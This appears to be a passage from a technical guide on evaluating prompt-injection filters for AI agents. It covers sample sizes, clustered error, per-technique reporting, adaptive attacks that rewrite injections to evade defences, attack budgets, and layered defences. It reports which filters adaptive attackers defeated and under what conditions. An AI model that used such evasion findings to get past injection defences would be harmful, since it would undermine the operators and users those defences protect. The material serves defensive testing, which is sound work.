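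They apply one threshold to all 16 datasets, which is sensible because an operator can't adjust the filter according to which benchmark an incoming email resembles. However, they appear to have chosen the threshold using the same held-out predictions they then scored, so the false-positive rate on new text could be above 1%. The deployed filter has also had extra training on internal data, so customers don't get quite the version that was tested.

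Confirming a low false-positive rate takes many harmless texts. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent texts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 texts with no false alarms. Difficult harmless texts, such as the security articles that caused so many false alarms in Google's web scan, belong in a separate set with its own result.

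### Count templates as well as texts

Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks, 50 from each of 20 templates, and the filter catches 95% of them. If all the results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. But a filter that catches one attack from a template will probably catch the others too. The intra-cluster correlation *ρ* measures this tendency. It is 1 if the filter catches either all or none of the attacks from each template, and 0 if knowing the result for one attack doesn't help predict the results for the others from its template.

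Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics called the design effect. For *n* attacks in groups of *m*,

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, and *n*_eff = *n* / DEFF

where *n*_eff is the effective sample size. If *ρ* is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.8 = 40.2, so the 1,000 attacks carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. The margin of error grows by the square root of 40.2, to roughly 9 points. This normal approximation is rough at such a small size, as the top of the interval would be above 100%. Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation, such as a beta-binomial model, for the final interval.

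The next table keeps *ρ* at 0.8 and the measured detection rate at 95%.

| Templates | Attacks per template | Total attacks | Effective sample size | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 24 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 25 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 238 | 2.8 |

With 20 templates, going from 100 attacks to 10,000 achieves almost nothing. Spreading 1,000 attacks over 200 templates cuts the margin by two thirds.

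The value of 0.8 is only an assumption, and at 0.1 the original test would have a margin of about 3.3 points. But high values do occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average correlation of 0.9. Correcting for this correlation widened a typical margin from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

A developer can also calculate the standard error directly from the results, without first estimating *ρ*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula

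SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (*s*_ic − *s̄*)(*s*_jc − *s̄*)]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, *s*_ic is 1 if the filter caught attack *i* from template *c* and 0 if it missed, and *s̄* is the overall detection rate. Suppose the filter catches everything from 19 templates and misses all 50 attacks from the twentieth. The detection rate is still 95%, but the margin is nearly 10 points.

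### Report each technique separately

That twentieth template might be the only example of its technique, in which case the filter scores 95% while failing completely against that technique. A less extreme case is a test with 900 attacks of a common type and 100 of a rare one. If the filter catches 99% of the common attacks and 45% of the rare ones, its overall rate is 93.6%.

Shire and Kim built a separate test set to expose such differences. They aimed for 200 attacks of each of six types, but encoded attacks and injections in tool data were too scarce, so the set has 1,097 attacks instead of 1,200. Two people who independently sorted 150 of the attacks by type agreed on 81% of them, so a small difference between two types may come from the labels.

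The developer should report each technique's detection rate with the number of templates used to test it, since 200 attacks from one template may amount to a single observation. The developer should also report which techniques the test attacks cover, because a technique with no test attacks has no detection rate.

### Test against an attacker who adapts

Fixed attacks can't test how well a filter withstands an attacker who learns from its responses. Geng and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on PIArena, using 13 datasets that include question answering, summaries and code completion. One fixed attack only states the attacker's request, and the other combines several known tricks. The adaptive attack rewrites the injection in response to the defence. The table gives average results for a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The first four defences are filters, PISanitizer cleans the text,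 and SecAlign++ is a model trained to resist injections.

| Defence | Task score without attacks | Success of plain request | Success of combined tricks | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
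| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% |

PISanitizer appears to work very well until attackers adapt to it. Attention Tracker stops nearly all attacks, but it also blocks so much legitimate text that the agent can hardly do its job. A test therefore has to include adaptive attacks and measure how useful the agent remains with the filter on.

How well a filter stops the same attack can depend on the task. PIGuard reduced the success rate of the combined tricks from 97% to 0% on short encyclopaedia passages, but only from 89% to 72% on long government reports. Length may be one reason, since small filters read a limited amount of text at a time. On two older benchmarks, PIGuard and Prompt Guard both reduced attack success to zero, so a developer who tested only on those benchmarks would have missed all of these weaknesses.

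The RETA study found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks had a success rate of 21.7% and adaptive ones 41.8%. These rates are averages of each defence's worst result. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 points.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the 12 published defences it studied, although almost no attacks had succeeded in most of the defences' original evaluations.

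### State the budget and check the attacker

An adaptive attack usually counts as successful if any attempt works, so the result depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 87% of the time. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports an 87% resistance rate, which would mislead a reader who didn't know that the attacker had only 150 queries.

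The test also needs a capable attacker. *RAISED* tried an existing adaptive attack on its defence, but in most configurations the attack never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that such a failure is not evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks. A tester can check an attacker by running it against a system with known weaknesses. If it fails there too, its failure against the new filter is only weak evidence that the filter is robust.

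Kaur gives the example of an attacker that defeats 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. It fails against 10% of weak defences and 90% of strong ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the defence is strong by nine. If the attacker instead defeats 85% of strong defences, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Even five failed campaigns by this second attacker would provide slightly less evidence than one by the first.

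Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the response to the previous one. A tester who reports 1,000 blocked prompts from two campaigns has two trials. To get more trials, the tester has to start new campaigns, each with a different person or random seed, and share nothing between them.

Before starting, the tester should also write down what the attacker knows and what each result would mean, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does in its test protocol. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to dismiss a bad result by calling the attacker unrealistic.

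### How realistic is a well-informed attacker?

That complaint is sometimes fair. Someone who posts copied injections across the web never sees a filter's score. An operator whose agent only summarises public pages could reasonably care more about such attackers than about an expert who can make hundreds of attempts.

The objection is much weaker for a filter that anyone can download, because an attacker can study it privately without alerting the company that uses it. Customers of a closed product can also see whether their own attempts work. The adaptive attackers in He and colleagues' study saw only the outcome of each attempt and still did better than the fixed attacks. The cost of such attacks is also falling. Google's researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, expect attacks on the web to become more sophisticated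 because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents.

Testers should try attacks at several levels of access, where the attacker gets no feedback, sees only the final outcome, or sees the filter's own verdict or score. An operator can then use the result for the level of access their product gives attackers. Keeping the filter's scores private may be worthwhile if only the best-informed attacker succeeds, but it won't help if an attacker with no feedback succeeds too.

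### What a static test can establish

A fixed set of attacks can prove that a filter is weak. If the filter misses half of a public collection, an adaptive attacker can do at least as well by reusing those attacks. Fixed tests also measure false positives on ordinary traffic, which don't depend on an attacker's skill, and show whether an update has made the filter miss attacks it used to catch.

A test with no failures is also informative, but less so for distinguishing between very low failure rates. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the odds of a 0.5% failure rate relative to a 1% rate rise by a factor of about 14. The odds of a 0.05% rate relative to a 0.1% rate rise by a factor of only 1.3. Her examples concern harmful answers from models, but the calculation also works for attacks that a filter misses. For a filter, the 520 prompts would have to come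 from about as many templates to be close to independent.

A static test result applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test set. A filter could catch every attack in the test and miss every attack of a type that the test left out. If the test set represents copied web injections well, the result can support a claim such as "catches at least 95% of copied web injections at a 1% false-positive rate", but not the claim that an attacker would find the filter hard to beat.

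### Using an imperfect filter as one layer

A filter that fails an adaptive test can still be worth running. Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed every filter they tested, say that filters are a useful but limited part of a broader defence because they are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks. An attacker who can only practise on the live system may also set off many alarms before finding an attack that works. The operator can use the number of attempts in an adaptive test to estimate roughly how much warning to expect, provided someone monitors the alarms.

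How much protection a second layer adds depends on whether the same attacks defeat both layers. Suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks and a later check misses 5%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If every attack that beats the later check also beats the filter, together they miss 5%, and the filter adds nothing. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that beat both. Stacking similar filters is therefore less promising than combining a filter with a control that works differently, such as requiring the user's approval for payments.

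A defence can pass a demanding adaptive test when the rule it enforces is simple enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but an output check written in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This check's task was easier than an injection filter's because the developer knew in advance what the secrets were.

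Before launch, an operator can switch the filter off and attack the agent again to see roughly how much damage a successful evasion would do. If that damage includes emptying an account, the operator should restrict what the agent can do, because even a filter that detects 99% of attacks will eventually miss one.
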